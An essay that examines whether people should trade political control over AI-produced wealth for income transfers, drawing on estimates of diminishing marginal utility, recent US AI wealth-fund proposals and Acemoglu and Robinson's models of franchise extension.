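# Giving Up Power for AI-Funded Wealth: Diminishing Marginal Utility and the Stakes of Relative Power

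## The bargain on offer and the argument against it

Proposals for sharing the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) may create usually promise people an income, such as a yearly payment, a stake in a fund, or a guaranteed standard of living. Under some possible arrangements, most people would consume far more than they do now, but a small group of owners or officials would control the AI systems that produce this wealth. One argument from economics and political philosophy is that people should reject such an arrangement almost regardless of how much income it offers. Extra consumption matters less the more people already have, and the power they would give up determines how much they receive later and how safe they are.

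The reason to expect such a choice is that ownership is much less evenly spread than brainpower, since each person has one brain. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. For the United States they cite Gini coefficients (0 when everyone has the same, 1 when one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. In their framework, a person's disposable income consists of after-tax earnings from capital, work and any AI the person owns, plus a lump-sum payment from the state. As AI takes over more tasks, the share from work shrinks towards zero, so a person without capital keeps pace with the rest of the economy only through the payment. Growiec and colleagues treat the tax rates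 and the payment as policy settings and compare their effects on inequality. The argument about power starts from the fact that, in a real country, somebody chooses those settings.

### A well with ten owners

Suppose ten families share the only well in a dry valley and vote each year on how much water each may draw. Each now draws 100 litres a day. This water is their consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses. A family uses its first litres for drinking and the next for cooking and washing, and a family with several hundred litres pours the last of them on flower beds. The extra wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of consumption is called marginal utility, and it falls as consumption rises. Economists describe how fast it falls with a number called curvature, written η.

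One family now offers the other nine 500 litres of water a day, permanently, in exchange for their votes. The water is a transfer, meaning money, goods or income-bearing assets given to people who don't control the source of the wealth. The votes are control rights, which are powers to decide or veto rather than rights to receive something. Along with their votes, the nine families would lose relative power, the ability to get one's way against others. Nobody can gain relative power unless somebody else loses it. A better pump could give all ten families more water, but giving each family ten votes instead of one would leave their relative power unchanged.

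The nine families that accept are better off the next morning, but they no longer decide how the valley shares its water. If the tenth family later cuts them to 40 litres, they won't have the votes to stop it. Those 40 litres are their fallback consumption, which is what a person is left with if the transfers end.

The ten families could also reach 500 litres by voting to buy the better pump and dividing the extra water among themselves. Everyone would get the transfer and nobody would sell a vote. The argument is not an objection to this arrangement, because it applies only where people have to give up power to get the consumption or lose power by accepting it. A good deal of confusion about AI dividends comes from treating every payment as if it were the tenth family's offer.

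### What three American proposals would hand over

The vaguest of the three comes from OpenAI, which calls the ideas in its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), "intentionally early and exploratory" on the paper's web page. One idea is a Public Wealth Fund in which every citizen would have a stake. The fund could invest in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns straight to citizens. The passage, reprinted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, offers citizens income but doesn't mention them voting the fund's shares, or anyone voting on their behalf. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI also leaves open how to finance the fund. A machine-written summary of the paper on progress.org, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), lists no target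 size for the fund and no rules for governing it.

It has not gone much further since. By June 9 OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, closed its inbox and begun choosing recipients for research grants. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a more definite plan, in which a government-run fund would hold 5 percent of OpenAI and similar stakes in other leading AI companies. In late November Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) still described this as an idea that Altman had reportedly discussed proposing.

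President Donald Trump has described his version in remarks to the press and public. On June 5, 2026, he told reporters aboard Air Force One that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies, according to *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI* by Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary. The British magazine Prospect reports that he also spoke in the Oval Office that month of "giving back something to the public" and promised that the public would become very rich. Both times he talked about money, but he did not say how large the stake would be, how it would be acquired, or who would vote the shares.

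Since then, the government has built up shareholdings company by company. Late in the year, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* took its count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, whose analyst complained that the administration had bought the stakes without approval from Congress. It is unclear whether the chipmaker Nvidia will be next. Trump said on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake but didn't want to be sued, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) lists voting rights among the questions any deal would have to settle. As of these reports, the government holds shares, but no plan of Trump's has given the public dividends from AI companies or votes in them.

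Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, put control first. His essay *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published shortly before his bill, promised the federal government voting shares and equal representation on company boards. The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, followed on June 18 and is the only one of the three proposals with enough detail to check. A company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics would owe a one-time tax, payable in newly issued stock, that leaves the Treasury with half the company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the plan by the think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a firm with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100. The new shares have to match the old ones class by class,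 which matters for control because founders often hold special shares with many votes each. The Treasury would receive as many of those as already exist. A further tax on later stock issues keeps the government's half from shrinking.

All the votes would go to a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The President would appoint its members from lists submitted by the leaders of both houses of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would fill as many board seats as its shares allow, and its directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without legal liability. Half the votes are enough to block an ordinary shareholder resolution but just short of enough to pass one alone.

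The bill is less definite about income. Each year 5 percent of the fund's average value would become available for direct payments and for services such as health care and housing, in whatever mix Congress chose. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, puts the first payment at more than $1,000 a person, which is about what 5 percent of $7 trillion comes to if Congress sends all of it out as checks. But the bill only authorizes the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money, so individual citizens would have no claim to a fixed sum. They would have no vote in any AI company either, but would elect the senators and the President, who choose the commissioners, who choose the directors.

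It is debatable whether that chain amounts to public power. The American Action Forum expects firms to start competing over who has the best relationship with the White House. That is an objection to the state holding any votes, and it carries some weight here too, because a commission with half the votes in every large AI company would have a lot of relative power over the citizens it acts for. The long terms, the party limit and the published voting record are meant to contain that power, but they don't remove it.

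The bill's prospects are poor. In August, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker BillTrack50, listed one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) rated it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

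None of these plans requires anyone to give up a vote, so none matches the tenth family's offer exactly. Altman's 5 percent proposal comes closest. Prospect worries that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong reason to help the companies and little reason to regulate them strictly, so the stake might work as insurance against regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". The magazine is guessing at Altman's motive, but the incentive it describes is more plausible. Norway, whose oil-funded wealth fund now manages over $2 trillion, still issues licences for drilling in the Arctic. In such a case the public would receive income and formally keep its power, but become less willing to use it.

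Norway also shows the opposite, so it is an awkward example for both sides. Norwegians own the fund through a state they elect, and they gave up no political rights to get it. A transfer on those terms resembles the jointly bought pump.

According to Prospect, American workers earned almost $12 trillion in total in 2024. The Sanders fund's first payout, about $350 billion, would be roughly 3 percent of that. The argument about power is meant to hold even for far larger transfers, ones that multiply what a person consumes by two, ten or a hundred.

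### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in order, it runs as follows.

1. Each further unit of consumption adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before.
2. Relative power decides how large and how secure all of a person's later consumption will be, and it decides their physical safety.
3. People who give up power find it hard to regain.
4. So almost no transfer is large enough to make up for giving up power.

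If any one of the three premises is false, the conclusion is in doubt. If the thousandth unit of consumption were worth as much as the first, a large enough offer could make up for almost any danger. If power had no effect on what people receive later, the nine families would lose only their votes and the dignity of having a say. And if power were easy to recover, they could take the water and reclaim their votes at the first sign of trouble from the tenth family.

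Premise 2 applies to more than income. Whoever controls the courts, the police and the weapons decides whether other people keep what they own and whether anyone may harm them, and even great wealth doesn't protect people from someone who can seize it. A contract may not help either, because a party with all the power may later have no reason to keep its promise (economists call this a commitment problem).

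The replies dispute different premises. People who reject the first premise, or at least think it has little force at the relevant scale, point to goods that an AI-rich economy might sell and nobody can buy today, such as cures or extra decades of healthy life. A person's next unit of consumption could then be worth a great deal even after their income had multiplied. Money may also lose value slowly for people who want to fund large projects or give it away.

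The best-known reply to premise 2 is that a small share of a vast economy is enough. If the people in control are rich enough, they can keep everyone else in comfort for a trivial fraction of their wealth, so even a powerless person's fallback consumption might be high by today's standards. This reply relies on premise 1, which implies that a modest share gives people most of the wellbeing that wealth can give. It also requires that the people in control care a little about the others, or at least have no reason to harm them.

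Another objection to premise 2 is that no single person has much power to lose. One family's vote in ten rarely settles the matter, so each family might sensibly sell its own. But if nine families sell to the tenth, the tenth controls the well. The objection therefore holds for each individual but not for the group, and the price at which someone would sell a single vote may be a poor guide to what all the votes are worth together.

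History offers some evidence against premise 3. Men without property, and later women, won the vote from parliaments they had no part in electing. But they had leverage because the economy needed their work and they could withhold it. If AI does that work, people who have given up their formal power might have much less to bargain with, and these precedents would count for less. A better answer to premise 3 may be to design the deal so that control expires unless voters renew it. This still depends on whether the people in control would honor the expiry date, which is the problem premise 2 raises.

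A reader can also accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Diminishing marginal utility is still positive, so unless wellbeing has a ceiling, a big enough transfer can in principle outweigh any fixed loss. The danger might also be small. If the nine families thought there was a one in a million chance that the tenth would ever cut them off, it would be odd for them to refuse 500 litres a day. The "almost" in the conclusion therefore depends on quantities that the premises don't supply: how much wellbeing the transfer adds, how bad the fallback would be, and how much giving up power raises the chance of ending up there.

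## How quickly extra consumption loses value

The tenth family's offer multiplied everybody's water by five. The value of a tenfold or hundredfold rise in consumption depends on the curvature, η. If η is high, most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings.

### The standard formula

Economists mostly use one formula for the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consumption c:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

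At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm, u(c) = ln c, replaces it. Marginal utility is c^(−η) in either case, so η alone determines how fast it falls at every level of consumption. At η = 0 it doesn't fall. At η = 1 an extra unit is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and at η = 2 a quarter as much. The logarithm has the longest history. Daniel Bernoulli, who invented the mathematical idea of utility, used it in 1738, according to Layard, Mayraz and Nickell in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2007).

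The table shows how much a rise from today's consumption is worth. If extra consumption never lost value, a doubling would count as 1, a tenfold rise as 9 and a thousandfold rise as 999.

| η | 2 times today | 10 times today | 1,000 times today | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 4.32 | 61.2 | none |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.37 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |

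Utility is bounded, meaning it has a ceiling, only when η is above 1, because each doubling of consumption adds 2^(1−η) times as much utility as the doubling before it. At η = 0.5 that factor is about 1.41, so each doubling adds more utility than the last. At η = 1 it is exactly 1, and every doubling adds 0.69. At η = 1.5 it is about 0.71, so the gains shrink, and even endless doublings add up to a finite total of 1/(η−1), which is 2 in this case.

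Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but it rises very slowly. If utility is zero for someone who spends $1 a day, it is about 7 for someone who spends $1,000 a day and about 69 for the owner of a galaxy who spends 10^30 dollars a day. Doubling spending adds 0.69 for each of them. Many people find these equal gains hard to believe. They think that going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year does more for a person's material comfort than going from $1 billion to $2 billion, which implies that η is above 1 at least somewhere between those incomes.

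At η = 2, losing half of today's consumption lowers utility by 1 unit, as much as unlimited wealth could raise it. The risk that a transfer can make up for is therefore very sensitive to η.

Utility can be bounded without reaching satiation, a level beyond which more consumption adds nothing. The standard formula never produces satiation. Even at η = 2, someone with a thousand times today's consumption would still gain from more, although only a thousandth of a unit of utility is left to gain. The argument about power requires only that the remaining gains be small next to what the person puts at risk. Evidence that the rich still get happier as they get richer refutes only satiation, although people sometimes cite it against diminishing marginal utility.

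### Estimates of η

Layard and colleagues estimated η from people's reported happiness rather than their choices. They used six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 observations of people aged 30 to 55. After converting all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, they looked for the value of η between 0 and 3 that best fitted the relationship between household income and reported happiness, holding age, sex, education, marital status and employment constant. The best value was between 1.19 and 1.34 in every survey, and a single value of 1.26 fitted all six, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Estimates were fairly similar for men and women, younger and older people, and couples and singles.

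This method could understate how useful money is to the well-off if people squeeze their answers together near the top of a scale that stops at 10. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this in German data, where their prediction errors were smaller for happier people, but correcting for it lowered η only to 1.24.

Another weakness matters more directly for AI transfers. The surveys compare people within the same country and year, so people with higher incomes are also richer than their neighbours, and some of their extra happiness may come from that relative position. A payment to everyone at once wouldn't produce that part of the gain. Research on advanced countries over time has found a much weaker link between national income and happiness than comparisons between individuals would suggest. If that is right, a general transfer brings a smaller gain than the surveys imply at every level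 of consumption, whatever η is.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed economists who had published on how governments should value the distant future. The 173 who recommended a value for η gave answers from 0 to 5, with a mean of 1.35 and a median of 1, so at least half chose a value at which utility has no ceiling. These answers are recommendations, not measurements, and the experts may have interpreted η differently. Drupp and colleagues point out that η can represent an ethical view about inequality between generations, how people like to spread their own spending over time, or their dislike of risk.

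Most other estimates come from behavior, such as how households spread spending over their lives, how much insurance they buy, and how their demand for food responds to income and prices. Pooling 1,711 estimates from 158 American and British studies gives a mean of 1.61, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. A smaller analysis of British data alone gives 1.5, with an interval that excludes 1. But the individual estimates vary widely. Among those based on lifetime spending, 14 percent are negative, which would mean that money becomes more valuable as people get richer, and 26 percent are above 5.

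Hammitt (2026) raises a deeper objection to inferring η from behavior in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a sure $40,000 and a coin toss that pays either $20,000 or $80,000. Logarithmic utility, where η is 1, fits her choice exactly. But the choice only shows how she ranks the toss against the sure sum, not that moving from $20,000 to $40,000 does her as much good as moving from $40,000 to $80,000. She might gain far more from the second step and simply dislike risk. Hammitt objects to estimates from saving for the same reason, since a person may just prefer to spend evenly over time.

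The objection fails if people are neutral towards risk in wellbeing itself, so that all their caution about money comes from its falling value. Hammitt reports that Matthew Adler and John Broome, who both write on the measurement of wellbeing, adopt this assumption. Hammitt concludes that without it, the weights for rich and poor have to rest on judgment. The problem seems less serious for the bargain over power than for comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Someone deciding whether to accept a transfer that might later stop faces a gamble, and the decision depends on how that person ranks gambles. However, estimates from risky choices vary the most. Layard and colleagues cite a range from 0 to 10 or even higher.

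Governments have had to pick a value of η anyway. The British finance ministry, HM Treasury, gives less weight to benefits that arrive later, partly because future people will probably be richer. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets η at 1. Multiplied by expected growth of 2 percent a year, that accounts for 2 percentage points of the 3.5 percent discount rate. The value was still 1 when an independent review reported in June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*. To weight gains to poor households more heavily than gains to rich ones, the ministry has relied on the estimate from Layard and colleagues. In the United States, federal guidance issued in 2023 supported such weights and used an η of 1.4. The government revoked it in 2025 and, as Hammitt notes, restored a 2003 version that doesn't endorse the weights.

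The next table shows what the main estimates imply for a hundredfold rise in consumption, on the same scale as before. If extra consumption did not lose value, the rise would count as 99.

| Estimate | η | Worth of a 100-fold rise | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, discounting guidance | 1.0 | 4.6 | none |
| Layard and colleagues, happiness surveys | 1.26 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Drupp and colleagues, mean of expert answers | 1.35 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
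| 158 American and British studies, pooled | 1.61 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Every row of the table supports the first premise of the argument about power. Whether utility has a ceiling is much less certain, because it has one only if η is above 1, and the plausible values start at 1. Small differences in η also change the ceiling a lot. Within the confidence interval of the happiness surveys alone, it could be anywhere from 2.7 to 6.3. These estimates are a poor basis for saying that no transfer could ever be enough, but a better one for the weaker claim that a hundredfold rise in consumption is worth only a few times as much as a doubling.

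### From today's incomes to a hundred times as much

All of these numbers describe ordinary incomes. In an article for the Washington think tank Equitable Growth (2025), an economist caps the weights given to people's incomes at 5 for the poor and 0.2 for the rich. The caps apply at about $14,000 and $140,000 a year after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size, and together they imply an η of about 1.4. Roughly 85 percent of American households fall between the two. Outside that range, the economist acknowledges, academics "know little" about the marginal utility of income. A transfer that multiplied income by a hundred would take someone with a weight of 1 from about $44,000 a year to $4.4 million, and most of that increase lies above the range the evidence covers.

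Layard and colleagues left out the 5 percent of people with the most extreme incomes at each end, after allowing for their other characteristics, partly because they suspected errors in the data. Among those people they saw no clear relationship between income and happiness. When they added a squared term, which let the curve bend a little more than a logarithm, the best fit to the European survey peaked at about seven times the average income and then fell. In the American survey, the peak was at about 150 times the average. Neither peak is credible, because a curve that fits well within the incomes the surveys cover can be badly wrong beyond them.

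A plain logarithm can also predict happiness scores above the top of the survey scale. In surveys like these, happiness rises by about 0.6 points on the 10-point scale for each unit of log income, so a hundredfold rise in income would add about 2.8 points and take a person who starts at 7.5 to 10.3. Wellbeing may keep rising after the scale has no room left to show it, or the logarithm may stop holding at some level of income.

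Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' daily emotional wellbeing, as distinct from their overall judgment of their lives, stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth, who used a smartphone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, found no such plateau. Killingsworth then reanalysed his data on about 33,000 employed Americans with Kahneman, and Barbara Mellers acted as facilitator. They concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) that the plateau exists only among the unhappiest fifth or so, whose happiness stops rising at about $100,000. For most other people happiness keeps rising roughly in line with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest group it rises faster than that above $100,000.

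η is close to 1 for most of these people and below 1 for the happiest at high incomes, while the unhappy minority comes close to satiation. So the finding weakens the case for a ceiling on happiness, but the effect of money is still modest. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers estimate that a fourfold difference in income affects happiness about as much as a weekend does.

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth reported that millionaires and billionaires were more satisfied with their lives than people who earned over $500,000 a year. This is some evidence against an early plateau. However, very rich people differ from others in many ways besides money, so the comparison can't show how much of their satisfaction the money caused. They can also buy only what is for sale today, which may be the biggest problem with extrapolating from them to AI-funded wealth.

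### Goods that nobody can buy yet

In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses, which he calls the Golden Horde after the Mongol state. Its economists could have measured only how much people benefit from having more horses. Owning a thousand horses is little better than owning a hundred, so their utility curve would have looked very flat at the top. But it would have contained no information about antibiotics or central heating, which eventually gave people a reason to want more money than any herdsman could have used.

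In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that growth models typically understate how much growth improves welfare because of how they treat new products. The paper also offers an answer to an old puzzle about saving. To explain why people demand a much higher return on shares than on safe assets, economists have to assume that marginal utility falls very steeply as consumption rises, with an η of around 30 according to the literature that Layard and colleagues cite. But if it fell that steeply, people who expected to be richer later should hardly save at all, because extra money would be worth so little to them by then. Saving makes sense if new products will make later money more useful. Marginal utility can therefore fall steeply with consumption at any one time but much more slowly as consumption grows over the decades.

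New goods lower the effective η over time without changing the η that surveys measure at one moment. Suppose that consumption grows k-fold while new products multiply marginal utility at every level of consumption by m. Marginal utility then falls by a factor of k^η / m, and the effective η is η − ln m / ln k. With a measured η of 1.5 and no new products, a hundredfold rise in consumption would cut marginal utility to a thousandth. If new products make money ten times as useful at every level of consumption, marginal utility falls only to a hundredth, and the effective η is 1. New products would have to make money a thousand times as useful to cancel the fall completely.

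No measurement settles how large m is likely to be, because nobody can survey people about goods that don't exist. In forum exchanges about the effect of fast AI growth on interest rates, one economist's central guess was that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it, and would probably do no more during an AI boom. Others thought that longer lives could make the next boom an exception.

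New goods also make it less clear what "a hundred times as much" means. Statisticians calculate growth in real consumption by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. A good that makes up 20 percent of spending and grows by 1 percent adds 0.2 percentage points to the total. Trammell points out that the resulting series behaves well only if everyone has the same preferences and would divide their budget in the same proportions however rich they were, which isn't true of real people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, a forum text, makes a similar point about national output. Output has tended to move with welfare over long periods, but that pattern depends on how quickly productivity rose in old goods compared with new ones, and AI could change it. A promised hundredfold rise might mean a hundred times as much of what people already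 buy, or it might include cures for diseases that today's millionaires still die of.

The objection is weaker against the bargain over power than against long-run forecasts. A person considering a transfer compares two lives in the same future, one with the transfer and one at fallback consumption. If new goods make money ten times as useful at every level of consumption, they multiply both the gain from the transfer and the loss from its withdrawal by ten, so the ratio between them stays the same. An invention that people can afford even at fallback consumption doesn't affect the comparison either, because it is available in both lives. The objection matters only for expensive inventions. A treatment that people can afford only at ten times today's consumption makes money more useful above that level but not below it, so η is lower at high consumption, where the transfer would put people.

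### Longer lives and extra computing

Some goods may keep their value however much of them a person has. Extra rooms in a house quickly lose their appeal, but an extra healthy year at 150 might be as good as one at 50. Some writers on the far future extend this to computing power, which might one day let people run their own minds for longer or at greater speed. They argue that the number of years someone could experience would grow almost in proportion to the energy they control, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

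If each extra year of life costs the same and is worth the same, utility rises in a straight line with spending and η is 0. If years get more expensive, so that length of life grows with spending to the power a, η is 1 − a. A life that lengthens with the square root of spending therefore gives an η of 0.5, which is well below any of the main estimates and implies no ceiling on utility. But someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year would value an endless life at only about 100 present years, so utility would have a ceiling again.

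Some evidence comes from what people pay for survival today. In the standard model, η can be no higher than the rate at which people's payments for small reductions in their risk of death rise with income. Pooled estimates put that rate at about 0.6, which is lower than nearly every estimate of η in the table. The economists who pooled the 158 studies set this result aside because they thought the model too crude to capture how people feel about the risk of being killed. They may be right, but the same worry applies to any confident claim about how much people would pay for another century.

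Even if η is close to 0 for years of life, longer lives don't clearly favor the bargain. A person who expects to live for a thousand years depends on the people in control for that long and has far more to lose if they stop paying. Also, if the law guaranteed everyone the treatment, nobody would need a large transfer to pay for it, but people whose lifespan depended on income would have a strong reason to want both the income and a say in whether it continues.

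### Giving and politics

Extra money loses value more slowly for people who want it to help others than for people who spend it on themselves. The thousandth malaria net protects a child about as well as the first, and only a very rich donor could supply everyone who needs one, so η is near 0 for this kind of spending.

Most people have both kinds of aim, so the marginal utility of money falls only until they would rather give the next dollar away than spend it on themselves. After that, each further dollar of the transfer is worth the same to them. Suppose someone values giving a dollar to a stranger at a hundredth of what their own next dollar is worth to them today. If η is 1 for their own consumption, they would begin giving away every further dollar once they consumed a hundred times as much as today. If η is 2, they would begin at ten times. The faster their own consumption loses value,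 the sooner they start giving. Most well-off people give away only a modest share of their income today, so either they care much less about strangers than this example assumes or their own consumption keeps its value longer than the higher estimates of η suggest.

This is probably the strongest of the three objections for a person who really has large charitable aims, because a hundredfold income could do much good before anyone took it away. It is weaker for political aims, because a campaign donation buys influence only relative to what the other side spends. A person with $1 million holds about two billionths of the world's roughly $500 trillion in wealth, and multiplying everyone's money by a hundred would not change that share. Someone who mainly cares about how society should be run would also be giving up control rights, which serve that concern more directly than money does.

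## How relative power decides what people receive later

If the nine families accept the tenth family's 500 litres a day and hand over their votes, their share of the water may later shrink, or the deliveries may stop. They may also have nobody to protect them from violence or neglect, and they can't reopen the deal if it goes badly.

A shrinking share is probably the mildest of these losses. If the tenth family later makes the well yield ten times as much and still delivers 500 litres, the nine families keep what they had and only miss the growth. How much they should mind depends on η. At η = 1, a rise from 500 litres to 5,000 would add 2.3 units to a family's utility, and a fall from 500 litres to 40 would subtract 2.5, so missing the rise is about as bad as the fall. At η = 2, the fall is about 13 times as bad as missing the rise. People who want to give money away have more reason to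 mind missing the growth.

Ending the transfers does more damage because it returns people to a level of consumption where each unit matters a lot. Economists have studied this danger more closely than the others, as an example of the commitment problem.

Neglect can hurt people even when nobody means them harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, et al., 2025) describes an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable even while total output grows. A payment fixed in dollars would then buy less and less, even if nobody cut it. People can also lose protection from violence through neglect, since a police force that answers only to the people in control may stop coming when others call.

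People can't correct any of this unless they can reopen the deal, because no agreement covers everything that might happen. If someone invents a treatment that doubles the human lifespan ten years after the nine families sold their votes, the contract won't cover it. Without votes, the families can ask for new terms but can't demand them.

### Paying only while the threat lasts

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) studied why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poor people who were likely to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, a well-known analysis of the commitment problem in politics, they argue that the elites feared revolution and that nobody would have believed a promise of payments without votes.

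In their model a rich minority governs and the poor majority has no vote. Each year goes as follows.

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are in a position to revolt. The chance that they are is q, and it is the same every year.
2. The elite either give the poor the vote permanently or keep power and choose a tax rate. The state divides the tax revenue equally among everyone.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. In a dangerous year a revolt always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but it destroys part of the country's capital.

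In a quiet year the elite pay the poor nothing, because a revolt would gain the poor nothing. In a dangerous year the elite are willing to pay, but the poor know that the payments will stop as soon as the danger passes. They therefore compare a revolt with one payment now and a few more in later dangerous years. If that is too little, the elite can prevent a revolt only by extending the vote. The poor majority then sets the tax rate every year and no longer has to rely on the elite's promises.

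A promise of yearly payments can lose most of its value if the elite pay only when threatened and threats are rare. Suppose people value a payment next year at 95 percent of the same payment today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.95. A payment of 1 every year, starting now, is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Now suppose the elite pay this year and afterwards only when a threat arises, on average one year in ten. The later payments would have been worth 19 if they had all arrived, so a tenth of them is worth 1.9 and the whole promise is worth 2.9. If no threat ever returns, the promise is worth 1.

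A payment T made only in years when the poor can threaten revolt is worth T × (1 + qβ/(1 − β)) to them, where q is the chance of a threat in any later year and β is the discount factor. If a revolt would be worth 8 to the poor on the same scale, after all the destruction, a believable promise of yearly payments would easily prevent it, but payments they could expect only one year in ten would not. Threats would have to arise in at least 37 percent of years for payments that depend on them to be enough.

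In the model, the elite can't make up for the quiet years by paying far more in the dangerous ones, because above a certain tax rate people move their capital into home production, which the state can't tax. That limit might not constrain the owners of advanced AI, who could perhaps afford to pay for decades in advance. But with diminishing marginal utility, rare large payments are worth less than the same money spread evenly, unless people can save them and trust that nobody will take the savings. The model leaves this out because it treats every unit of income as equally valuable.

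Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the more often the poor can threaten revolt, the less likely they are to get the vote, because frequent threats make the elite's promise of continued payments credible. They use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. In their account, greater inequality makes extending the vote more likely, because it makes revolt harder to prevent with payments alone.

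Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the proposition behind these results in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, a working paper with the same main title as the earlier paper. The original proposition is least reliable when threats are almost frequent enough for payments to work. If the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, a single payment may persuade them to wait, so the elite can put off reform. When threats are rare enough, the wait is too long and only getting the vote will satisfy the poor.

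In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, people who could threaten the elite only occasionally exchanged that threat for votes, which they could use every year. The bargain over AI wealth reverses this trade, with the tenth family offering people payments to give up their votes.

### How well the history fits

Britain is the main case. Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Luddite riots, the Peterloo massacre and the Swing riots took place in the two decades before the first reform. The second, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, came shortly after riots in Hyde Park in July 1866. Redistribution followed, as taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Germany and Sweden became democracies amid the turmoil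 at the end of the First World War.

Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as saying "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread Grey's statements, which he thinks don't show that the reform responded to the threat of rebellion. He also finds errors in how they present the evidence. This weakens the case for 1832 more than the case for 1867.

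Party competition is a rival explanation, since politicians may extend the vote to people they hope will vote for them at the next election. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 reform but lost the election that followed. The reform also added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the Conservatives were strongest. These facts suggest that Disraeli wasn't trying to win votes, but he may have tried and misjudged, and one election can't rule that out.

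Votes for women are harder to fit into the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution, and they attribute women's enfranchisement mostly to changing social values. They add that it shifted little income from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist. This is an important exception to the argument about power, because people sometimes share control when they come to think they should, at least if they lose little by it.

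The history makes it plausible that threats drove several of the main reforms, but it covers only a few countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call the American evidence more mixed. The model's logic doesn't depend on the history, though. If the people in control can stop paying without harming themselves, recipients have to rely on their goodwill.

### What restrains a ruler who doesn't need workers

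Someone could use the Coase theorem to argue that it shouldn't matter who controls the AI systems. According to the theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will agree on whatever produces the most, no matter who owns what at the start. If the same held in politics, the people in control would run the economy as productively as possible and share the proceeds under a contract with everyone else.

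Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, replies that bargains over political power break down because the state is what enforces contracts. When one party is the state, or a group that controls it, no higher authority can make that party pay. Rulers are also exposed to this problem. A ruler might be willing to step down in return for a pension, but he couldn't force the citizens to keep paying it afterward. A small group in charge of AI could refuse to share control even if the public offered good terms, because the public's promise would be no more enforceable than the group's own.

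*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, provides some evidence for this. Groups reached better outcomes when the rules gave them more ways to commit themselves, even when doing so required shifting power from one player to another. Players in a laboratory can't overturn the rules by force, so the experiment supports the logic of the theory more than its predictions about rulers.

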